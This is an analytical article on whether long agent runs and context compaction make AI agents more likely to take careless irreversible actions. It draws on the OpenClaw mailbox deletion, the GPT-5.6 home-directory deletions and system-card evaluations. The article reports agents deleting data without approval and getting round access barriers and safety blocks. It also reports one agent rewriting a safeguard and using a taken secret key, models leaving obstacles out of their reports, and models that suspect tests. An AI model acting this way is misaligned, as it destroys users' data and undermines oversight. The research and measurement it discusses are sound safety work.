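# Does long-horizon context growth make AI agents more likely to take careless irreversible actions?

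## What grows during a long agent run, and what counts as a careless irreversible action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. People use agents to write software, do research, manage files and handle mail, and a single job can run for hours with nobody watching. As the job goes on, the record of what the agent has read and done gets longer, until the software that runs the agent has to cut it down. This process may make the agent more likely to take an irreversible action, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment, without first making a check that it should have made. Whether it does depends on what is growing and which mistakes count.

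Suppose a user gives an agent access to a mailbox of 6,000 messages and writes, "Tidy this up. Archive the newsletters, leave anything from my accountant alone, and do not delete anything until I confirm." The agent can finish archiving the newsletters, but the other two instructions are standing constraints, which stay in force for the whole run.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness (some researchers call it a "scaffold"), runs the tools, keeps the record and controls what the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the user's message. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a final message to the user, which ends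 the loop. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

In the mailbox, the first request might list fifty messages, the second might open one, and the third might archive it. Every listing and opened message stays in the prompt for all later calls.

The transcript is the full record of instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. The context is the part of the transcript, or the summary of it, that the model receives when it chooses an action. The two are the same early in a run but differ later because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one call, measured in tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word). An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, as Bolin points out, and that can exhaust the window.

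Most of what fills the context is tool output. In a worked example from *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, a research agent read eight long documents, took notes and wrote a comparison. By the end, its context held 335,279 tokens, and the contents of the files made up 96.3% of them. Records of tool calls, including the agent's notes, made up 1.9%, the agent's other writing 1.7%, and the user's instructions 0.1%, or about 357 tokens. Eight documents of about 40,000 tokens each make this an extreme case, and the user's messages would take up a larger share if the user kept talking to the agent. Still, the mailbox run would look similar, with two sentences of instruction and a large amount of other people's mail.

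### Four quantities that grow together

The phrase "the context gets longer" conflates four quantities: tokens in the context, steps (each a call to the model and the tools it requests), compactions (when the harness shortens the context), and consequential actions. A consequential action changes something outside the transcript that someone could care about. Archiving, deleting, sending, paying and overwriting count, but reading a message does not.

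Suppose that the mailbox agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and that its harness compacts at 180,000. Its run might go like this:

| Point in the run | Tokens in context | Steps so far | Compactions so far | Consequential actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first few messages | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Just before the first compaction | 180,000 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| Just after the first compaction | 8,000 | 71 | 1 | 40 |
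| End of the run | 120,000 | 185 | 2 | 110 |

The number of tokens in context repeatedly rises and falls during a run, while the other three counts only go up. If agents had more accidents late in their runs, any of the four could be the cause, and we couldn't identify which from a study that recorded only when each accident happened.

These do vary separately in real runs. The research agent in He's example reached 335,279 tokens in five steps, with no compactions and nothing more consequential than taking notes. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents the same long research and programming tasks and varied the context length at which the harness compacted. At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models in the study compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, those models and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between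 0.7 and 2 compactions. The number of compactions therefore depends partly on a setting that an engineer picks, and is by itself a poor measure of how long or hard the task was.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, criticises researchers for using "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. A long-horizon task takes many steps. A long-context model can attend to many tokens at once. A system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available at a later one. A harness that summarises aggressively can therefore run a very long task in a short context. The meaning of "turn" also varies. For Bolin, a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and may contain hundreds of tool calls, while in the log that He prints, it is a single call to the model.

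### How compaction works

Compaction replaces older context with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. The harness triggers it when the token count passes a threshold, which Salle and colleagues put at 90 to 95% of the context window in most harnesses. Docker's agent software uses 90% by default. Some systems use a fixed number of tokens instead, so a bigger window does not guarantee fewer compactions. Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for an earlier version of the company's feature, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, which is only 15% of a million-token window.

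The harness then inserts a message asking the model to summarize the work so far, with wording that differs between products. The default message in Anthropic's documentation asks for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. The message in OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, does ask for constraints that should persist, though the summaries often omitted them.

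The harness then builds a fresh context. In OpenCode, it contains the system prompt (the general instructions that the harness supplies), the summary and an instruction to carry on. The user's original message is gone. In the mailbox case, only that message contains the words "do not delete anything until I confirm", so the rule stays in the context only if the summary repeats it.

Finally, the agent continues from the summary. When the research agent in He's example repeated the job with compaction on, a 2,783-token summary replaced everything before it, and the next step began with a context of 5,635 tokens. If the run goes on long enough, the harness compacts again, and the second summary draws on the first. A rule that the first summary omitted will not come back unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it written down.

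Self-summarisation, in which the agent's own model writes the summary, is the usual arrangement, but there are others, and they put different things at risk:

- **Dropping old turns.** Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, an article from the coding company Cursor, describe a sliding window that discards the oldest context with no summary at all. The user's first instruction would be among the first things to go, unless the harness pins it in place.
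- **Clearing old tool outputs.** The harness swaps old results for a short placeholder and leaves the user's messages and the record of each call alone. Anthropic's *Context editing* offers this, along with a similar option for old passages of the model's reasoning. The mailbox agent would keep its rules, and would know that it had opened a message, but would have to open it again to find out what was in it.
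- **Keeping part of the context word for word.** Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that summarises only the older turns and keeps recent ones intact. OpenAI at one time kept all the user's messages, according to documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*. Its current guide promises less: the compacted context "can also include retained items".

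OpenAI's version also encrypts the item that replaces the older context, and the company does not intend people to read it. The mailbox's owner therefore couldn't open it and look for the rule about deleting, as they could with an ordinary summary.

Developers have also begun to train models to work with compaction. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model natively trained to work across several context windows this way. Cursor trains its model Composer similarly. Cassano and Rush explain that the final reward for a task applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so summaries that lose critical information become less likely. On one hard programming problem, Composer worked for 170 turns and cut more than 100,000 tokens down to about 1,000. This training should make summaries better at whatever the reward measures. But if the reward depends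 only on the finished code, the model isn't penalized for a summary that drops a prohibition unless breaking the prohibition spoils the code.

### When an action is irreversible

Whether a command is irreversible depends on the means available to undo it. Suppose the mailbox agent permanently deletes 200 old messages. If the user made a backup last night, they can restore the messages in ten minutes, but without a backup the messages are lost. A sent email is harder to undo, because a backup can't remove the copy in the recipient's mailbox.

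Several recent papers base definitions on this idea, but they classify actions differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses two categories, and counts an effect as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Deleting a file from a remote store outside that software's control is therefore irreversible, even if an administrator could recover the file. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4, based on the recovery mechanisms available to whoever is acting. Because backups vary by installation, the same action may be recoverable on one machine but not another.

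*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by the cost of undoing them. Some actions change nothing, some can be reversed exactly, typically at low cost, some can only be compensated for, at a cost, and some cannot even be compensated for. The paper proves that the cost of compensation is unavoidable once the agent has acted, though the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, this means that a tool with an undo function can lower the cost of undoing a past action, but a better model or prompt cannot.

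For everyday accidents, the best definition of an irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo with acceptable expense and effort, using the means available. What counts as acceptable is open to argument, and should be, because a payment that the bank will return for a small fee is much easier to recover than one that requires a lawsuit. The available means can also change over time. If a trash folder empties itself after thirty days, a deletion is reversible only until then.

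The definition is based on the effect because undoing the command may not reverse it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who restores a local file after the software containing it has already been released, which does not recall the release. In the mailbox example, recovering a deleted invitation in June does not help if the reply was due in May.

### When it is careless

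An irreversible action is careless if an agent takes it without the permission or check that the situation called for, while pursuing its assigned task. "Careless" describes the action and its circumstances, not what goes on inside the model. For example, an agent can permanently delete 200 messages without being careless if the user has confirmed the list. Deleting them without asking would be careless even if all 200 turned out to be junk.

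Often nobody has stated a rule. OpenAI's system card warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that wipe out data. A user who says this hasn't forbidden anything, but most people would expect the agent to check the folder's contents first. How much checking a situation calls for is a matter of judgement, and reasonable graders will sometimes disagree.

Carelessness is different from obeying a harmful request. If a user asks an agent to break into a former colleague's mailbox and empty it, and the agent complies, it has done what the user wanted, and its mistake is failing to refuse. OpenAI covers harmful tasks and data-destructive actions under separate headings, with separate training for each. Another heading covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

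Knowingly breaking a rule is another category, and it is harder to distinguish from carelessness. Some of the agents that Salle and colleagues tested cheated on programming tasks whose instructions prohibited copying the original program or going online. The cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so a lossy summary cannot have caused it. This does not quite show that the agents broke the rules knowingly, since a rule can be in the context and have little influence on what the model does. An agent's written reasoning is much better evidence if the agent mentions the rule there and then works around it.

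Suppose that at step 150 the mailbox agent permanently deletes 200 messages without confirmation or a backup (something close to this has happened to a real mailbox). This could have happened in at least four ways. First, the per-action risk, the probability that a given consequential action is a careless irreversible one, may have been small and constant, and the agent took enough actions for one to go wrong. Second, the rule about deleting may still have been in the context, but the model followed it less reliably as the mail piled up, which is dilution. Third, a summary may have left the rule out, which is constraint loss. If that summary kept the instruction about the accountant and dropped the one about deleting, its retention, the share of constraints still present after compaction, was one half. Fourth, the rule may have survived, but the agent lost track of the state of its work and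 mistook the user's approval of an earlier batch for approval of this one.

An approval gate, a rule in the harness that holds an action until a person or a separate check approves it, could have stopped the deletion in all four cases. But the agent was as careful at step 150 as at step 5 only in the first case.

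## How often do agents take destructive actions, and what do the known incidents show?

The best-known accident of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, who was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work around the clock. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the exchange on his weblog.

Yue first tried the agent on a small test mailbox, where it worked well. She then set it to work on her real one, asking it to suggest what it would archive or delete and adding, "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the real mailbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and during the compaction the agent lost her instruction and started deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW".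 The agent kept running commands. One command included a comment about a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

Her diagnosis fits how many harnesses work, but the screenshot can't confirm it because it shows the agent's commands, not the summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds no independent evidence, since it rests on a single news article about her account. If the summary did contain the instruction, the cause would have to be something else, such as dilution.

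Constraint loss would also explain only why the agent started deleting. Yue sent her stop messages after that, so the compaction she blamed can't have removed them. Perhaps the harness held new messages back until the agent finished its turn, so the model didn't receive them in time. The remedy would then be a stop button that works from a phone. Or perhaps the model received the messages and kept deleting, which would be a much more worrying fault. Her account doesn't show which happened.

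It is also unclear how much Yue lost. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds were deleted. The action was careless either way, but the agent's own comment mentions trashing messages, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

The runs on the small and large mailboxes probably differed in tokens, steps and consequential actions as well as in compactions, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of compaction. But the comparison does show that a small test can mislead even careful users. If the test mailbox was too small to trigger compaction, Yue couldn't learn from it whether her rule would survive compaction. Researchers have since re-created the case in a laboratory to isolate that effect, and a later section describes their results.

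### Deletions without a lost rule

Agents also destroy data in ways that don't require a long context. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, some users lost their files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. They had turned on full-access mode and were running the model without a sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits which files an agent can touch.

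The model tried to set up a temporary directory by overwriting `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. It accidentally deleted the whole home directory, where most people keep their documents and projects. This kind of mistake can happen if an agent changes `$HOME` in one command and deletes the "temporary" directory in another, after the change has lapsed. OpenAI called it an honest mistake and did not attribute it to a forgotten rule or a context summary.

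Session length could still have contributed to some of these cases. An agent that misremembers where a variable points has lost track of the state of its work, which may happen more easily late in a run. We can't tell whether it did here, because The Decoder gives no session lengths. It reports that the deletions happened "in a handful" of cases and that OpenAI considers them extremely rare, but it doesn't give the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI announced a post-mortem, extra safeguards and new documentation to steer users towards safer permission modes. Those modes would help at any context length, because a sandbox limits the damage regardless of what the model remembers.

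OpenAI had seen a related tendency before the release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models go beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody asked for, though the absolute rates remain low. According to The Decoder's summary of the card, the model may look for an alternative and do something destructive when it should have asked the user.

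OpenAI says that system prompts telling the model to be especially persistent make this worse. That could matter a good deal in long runs. Where only the system prompt is sure to survive compaction, as in OpenCode, an agent could keep the developer's instruction to persist but lose an instruction to ask first that the user typed into the chat.

### What OpenAI measures

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, offer something closer to a rate. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the agent a task in an environment where testers had planted user changes and data that it could easily overwrite. One score is based only on whether the agent avoids overwriting them. Because an agent could do well on that score by doing nothing, a combined score also requires it to complete the task. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance alone and matched it on the combined score. The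 larger models generally did better than Terra and Luna at finishing complex tasks without such conflicts.

The results are nearly tied, but OpenAI's method changed. It had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even without those prompts, partly to make the models more autonomous. Trained behavior has an advantage in long runs because it can't be lost when the context is summarized, though a user's rule about a particular mailbox still has to be in the context.

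OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a more direct test of the value of a written rule. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications, and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe route to completion. The models did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. These are some of the results for Sol and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

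| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The confirmation policy is a standing constraint, so the gap between the columns roughly indicates how much more often an agent might act without authorisation after losing one. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions about five times as often. Astra's rate rose much less, from 4.3% to 6.8%, which suggests that the newer model depends less on being given the rule. Losing a policy through compaction isn't quite the same as never having had one, because an agent that has worked under a policy for an hour may still have a record of its own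 requests for approval and might continue the pattern.

Astra's zeros don rule out occasional failures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials alongside the rates, and no failures in 300 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The categories must also have different denominators, since Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions is higher than its rate of misaligned outcomes of any kind. Because OpenAI built the tasks to be adversarial, none of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user will lose data.

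Another result in the card suggests that Astra still depends on explicit rules in some settings. The UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). That is a large effect for a few words of instruction, though attacking a stranger's software is a different failing from carelessly emptying a mailbox, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute also found that Astra often asked the user for permission, and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

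OpenAI separately tested what its models do when they are blocked. In one set of tasks, the agent had just hit a barrier in its environment, such as an access error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another set, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, and Astra never did. The stakes in the first set were mostly low, but the behaviour resembles the substitution that caused trouble with GPT-5.6, because the agent treats an obstacle as part of the problem it has to solve.

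To estimate rates in ordinary work, OpenAI used 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, had Sol and Astra each regenerate that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitoring model then graded the results for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. The monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above 73 times, or about once every 740 tasks, and Astra 34 times, or about once every 1,600.

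That is a real improvement, but level 3 covers more than careless deletion. It also includes disabling monitoring systems, getting around security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. None of the four Astra cases that OpenAI describes is a deletion. In one, the agent took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages; in another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked it from deploying unreviewed code. Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This doesn't seem to explain the difference in level-3 flags, since Astra still had about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced that suspicion.

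According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its newer November models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such omissions are a problem when an agent works unattended, because the user may rely on the report to find out what went wrong. Mowshowitz also expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and therefore interprets a similar score as a sign that alignment has worsened.

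### What Anthropic reports

According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore a safety constraint, whether stated or implied by common sense. This is close to "careless" as defined earlier, but it also includes reversible actions and cases where the model knowingly breaks a rule.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, another unofficial account, reports that Mythos Preview attempted destructive actions in 0.3% of cases when Anthropic tested for them in production. Mythos Preview also behaved less destructively than the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic resampled sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent. The exact percentage is second-hand and deserves less weight than the trend of newer models acting less destructively, which OpenAI's results also show.

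Destructive actions can become rarer without the total damage falling. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes Mythos Preview as both the best-aligned model Anthropic had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less because of its good record. Users who trust an agent more will presumably give it longer tasks and larger mailboxes to manage.

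Anthropic's findings on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, suggest that forgetting doesn't explain every destructive action. Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. If that is right, a better compaction summary wouldn't have prevented them, because the model still had the information that the action was wrong. Someone who found such an action late in a long transcript could easily blame compaction by mistake.

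Most people can use only the Claude Fable version of these models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards have little bearing on careless deletion, where the user has asked for nothing harmful.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, and a long run contains hundreds of them, so this rate will be far lower than a per-task rate even if the agents are equally careful. OpenAI's simulation counts final turns, each of which may contain many tool calls. Because the two companies count different units, these percentages shouldn't be used to rank their models.

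### No results by context length

OpenAI does not break down any of the Astra results above by context length, number of steps or number of compactions. The results show that Astra is less destructive than Sol, but not whether either model is more destructive at 180,000 tokens than at 15,000. Yet for GPT-5.6, OpenAI set out to show how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, because a curve gives a fuller picture than one score.

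OpenAI also considers length in other safety tests. It reports that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) better than Sol, including over longer runs. It tests mental health conversations with simulated users who keep talking, on the grounds that some problems may emerge only in long exchanges, and the same reasoning applies to an agent with access to someone's files.

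The Codex simulation could supply part of the missing breakdown, since each task starts from a real conversation whose length can be measured. But 34 flags are very few to divide. If the longer half of the conversations carried twice the risk, it would have about 23 flags and the shorter half 11, a gap barely distinguishable from chance. If it carried 50% more risk, the split would be roughly 20 to 14, which could easily arise by chance. A breakdown that showed no clear trend could therefore still miss an effect that matters to users.

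### Why incidents cannot give a rate

The home-directory deletions show that an agent can destroy data even when there is no report that it lost a rule. Yue's case, if her diagnosis is right, shows that losing a rule can be enough to start the damage. Measuring how often either happens would also require counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, which people rarely report.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people set agents to work on their mailboxes, and ten of the runs end in disaster, eight of them after a compaction. Those ten incidents alone can't show whether compaction is associated with higher risk, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 runs included a compaction. If 900 did, the risk was about 0.9% with compaction and 2% without it. If only 100 did, the risk was 8% with compaction and about 0.2% without it.

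Publicly reported incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Yue's spread partly because of her job, and the same incident might have gone unnoticed if it had happened to someone in another field. The reported causes are skewed too. A user who knows that the harness compacted the context can easily name that as the cause, whereas someone whose agent deletes a folder at the third step will probably blame the prompt or the model. Company disclosures are more useful for learning how incidents happen than how often. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with a selection of six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months, so it can't be used as a count.

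The companies themselves are better placed to measure how often agents take destructive actions. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers. The monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI warns that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of earlier models. This may not matter much for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could catch many of them from the actions alone. A company with this kind of monitoring can count uneventful runs as well as flagged ones, and could compare their context lengths.

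## Are long runs riskier only because they contain more actions?

Accidents probably occur in a larger share of long runs than of short ones. This alone wouldn't show that agents become less careful, because a long run contains more actions that can go wrong.

Let p be the per-action risk and n the number of consequential actions in a run. If p never changes, the agent has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one action without a careless irreversible mistake, and a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting through all of them. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

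1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1%. The total risk is then about 2% for a run with 20 consequential actions and about 39% for a run with 500, even though the agent is as careful on the last action as on the first.

Now suppose that p doubles to 0.2% for the second 250 actions, which raises the total risk to about 53%. An agent with a constant p of 0.15% would have the same total risk, so we can't tell from the total whether p rose during the run. We need to find out whether context growth raises p.

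The formula assumes that actions are independent, which is unrealistic because an agent that has misread a rule may break it many times in a row. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version without this assumption in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. If every opportunity to break a rule carries a risk of at least ε, whatever has happened so far, the total risk over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Here n counts only opportunities to break a rule, so reading another 500 messages doesn't add to the total risk unless it changes the risk of a later action. Shen and colleagues treat context growth as something that may, but need not, raise that risk.

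Robots also break safety rules in more runs when tasks give them more chances to do so. On simulated household tasks in *SafeManip* (2026), robots broke at least one safety rule in 12% of runs on the simplest tasks and 60% on the longest. But one measure of danger, the exposure to unsafe states per event that could cause one, fell as tasks got longer, which the whole-run rates don't show.

### Separating steps from context

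Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to find out whether agents fail because of the number of steps or the length of the context. Mittal starts from the exposure formula, restated in terms of success. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. Under this geometric decay, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Mittal tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task, with lengths from 2 to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model had to track account balances through a series of transactions, follow a variable through repeated changes, or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. A program checked every answer.

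The geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But some of the most striking results don't fit it. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, so geometric decay would predict about 76% at 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B failed at every length, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4, which contradicts Mittal's claim that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero.

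To separate the effect of step count from that of context length, Mittal presented the three tasks that didn't involve tools in three ways. In the normal version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. The "compressed" version kept the same instructions and number of turns, but the model saw only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state. In the "padded" version, the model received all the instructions in one message. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the normal version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. Mittal concludes that step count drives the decline, not context length, and warns developers that cutting the context is likely to backfire.

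The warning is better supported than the conclusion. The compressed context was shorter but also lacked some of the model's earlier work, so its poor results may come from missing information. The padded version doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because each added step still adds another instruction to read.

A cleaner test would keep the steps the same and add irrelevant text. Serval (2026) did this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a 400-step record-keeping task. The model had to increase a counter by one at each step. It never made a mistake in the counter without the extra text, but when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. The extra text had much less effect, if any, on how well the model processed the current record. Added context can therefore cause errors even when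 the number of steps is fixed, and it can damage one ability far more than another.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This drop may not mean that p rises, because the averages may include steps taken after the first mistake. If a model gets one account balance wrong, its later balances can be wrong even if it handles each new transaction correctly. To see whether p rises, we need the rate of first mistakes among runs that have had none so far.

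Mittal's projections for longer tasks also warrant caution. Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models might explain the gap.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence that mistakes become more likely as a run goes on. The researchers asked models to keep a running total and replaced the earlier turns with histories containing a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, except in models that reason before answering.

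None of these experiments measured careless irreversible actions. A wrong total is a failure of competence, and an agent that gets worse at arithmetic may still ask before it deletes anything. The models are also old. All nine of Mittal's models date from 2025 or earlier, and when Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5, it could already carry out more than 2,100 steps of the running-total task in one turn.

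### Longer tasks are harder

In real use, long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Reorganising ten years of mail, for example, will probably involve more ambiguous messages than archiving 20 newsletters.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined AI agents' results on 170 tasks of different lengths, collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A constant hazard fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next moment however far it is into the task, with time measured by how long a person would need for the task. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

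In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned this view after Gus Hamilton found that success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. That would mean agents become less likely to fail as they go on. But Ord had already suggested another explanation in a footnote to the first paper. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging them can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

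For example, suppose people start 1,000 mailbox runs, each of which stops at its first accident. In half of them, the user's instructions are clear and p is zero. In the other half, the instructions are ambiguous and p is 0.2%. The average per-action risk at the start is 0.1%. By the 500th action, about 63% of the ambiguous runs have had an accident and stopped, so most of the remaining runs have clear instructions, and the average risk among them all is only about 0.05%. Agents would appear to get safer with practice, though p has not changed in any run. The same process could hide a real increase in p, because riskier runs tend to stop early.

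Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. A curve of success against task length that seems to show a falling hazard could also come from tasks in which the hazard is constant or rising. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this.

Zhao then tested whether the same steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, and the first 24 steps of each 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model showed a larger drop at longer lengths. The biggest part of the effect seems to have come from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

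This result makes it difficult to learn about late steps by comparing short tasks with long ones, because the long task was already harder during the steps they shared. It is also further evidence that a longer input can cause mistakes, at least in calculations. However, these weren't agent tasks, and nothing in them could be deleted.

Studies of coding agents have a similar problem. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern for all 19 agents they examined. But when they compared agents on the same task, successful runs were longer. Across 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Hard tasks make runs longer and more likely to fail, which explains much of the original pattern.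 The same-task comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the agents that succeed on a task tend to be the better ones.

Failure can also make a run long. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 914 failed attempts in which coding agents had found the right place to edit. In 29% of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained at the end. Redoing work lengthens the transcript, so a long transcript may result from confusion that began early.

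### Risky steps come late

The kinds of action in a run change as it proceeds. Programmers test software before they release it, people usually write a message before they send it, and cleanup comes last almost by definition. The mailbox agent will probably list and read messages first, then archive some, and empty the trash at the end.

Suppose that, at any point in a run, archiving a message carries almost no risk and deleting one carries a 1% risk. If the agent does all its archiving before it starts deleting, its average risk per action will jump when the deletions begin, even though context growth has no effect. To detect an effect of context growth, we would have to compare similar deletions made at different context lengths.

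Good working habits can strengthen this pattern. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit at about the ninth step, while one using the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately. A careful agent may therefore take more of its consequential actions late in the run, when its context is longer, because it checked things first.

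Even in a controlled experiment like Serval's, errors can rise late in a run because the later tasks are harder. The model had to recognise records it had already seen, and its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to about 1.1% afterwards. But a repeat of a record from 300 steps earlier can't occur before step 300, so the hardest repeats all came late. The miss rate for repeats at short distances didn't rise. However, the model reported new records as old ones 39 times after step 200, compared with once before it, so the timing of the hard repeats doesn't explain everything. The experiment can't show whether the cause was time, context length or the number of records to remember.

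### Persistence

An agent may also do more damage in long runs because it keeps working after it meets an obstacle. Developers want this persistence, since an agent that stops at the first error message can't finish a long job, but it also gives the agent more chances to do something its user wouldn't approve of.

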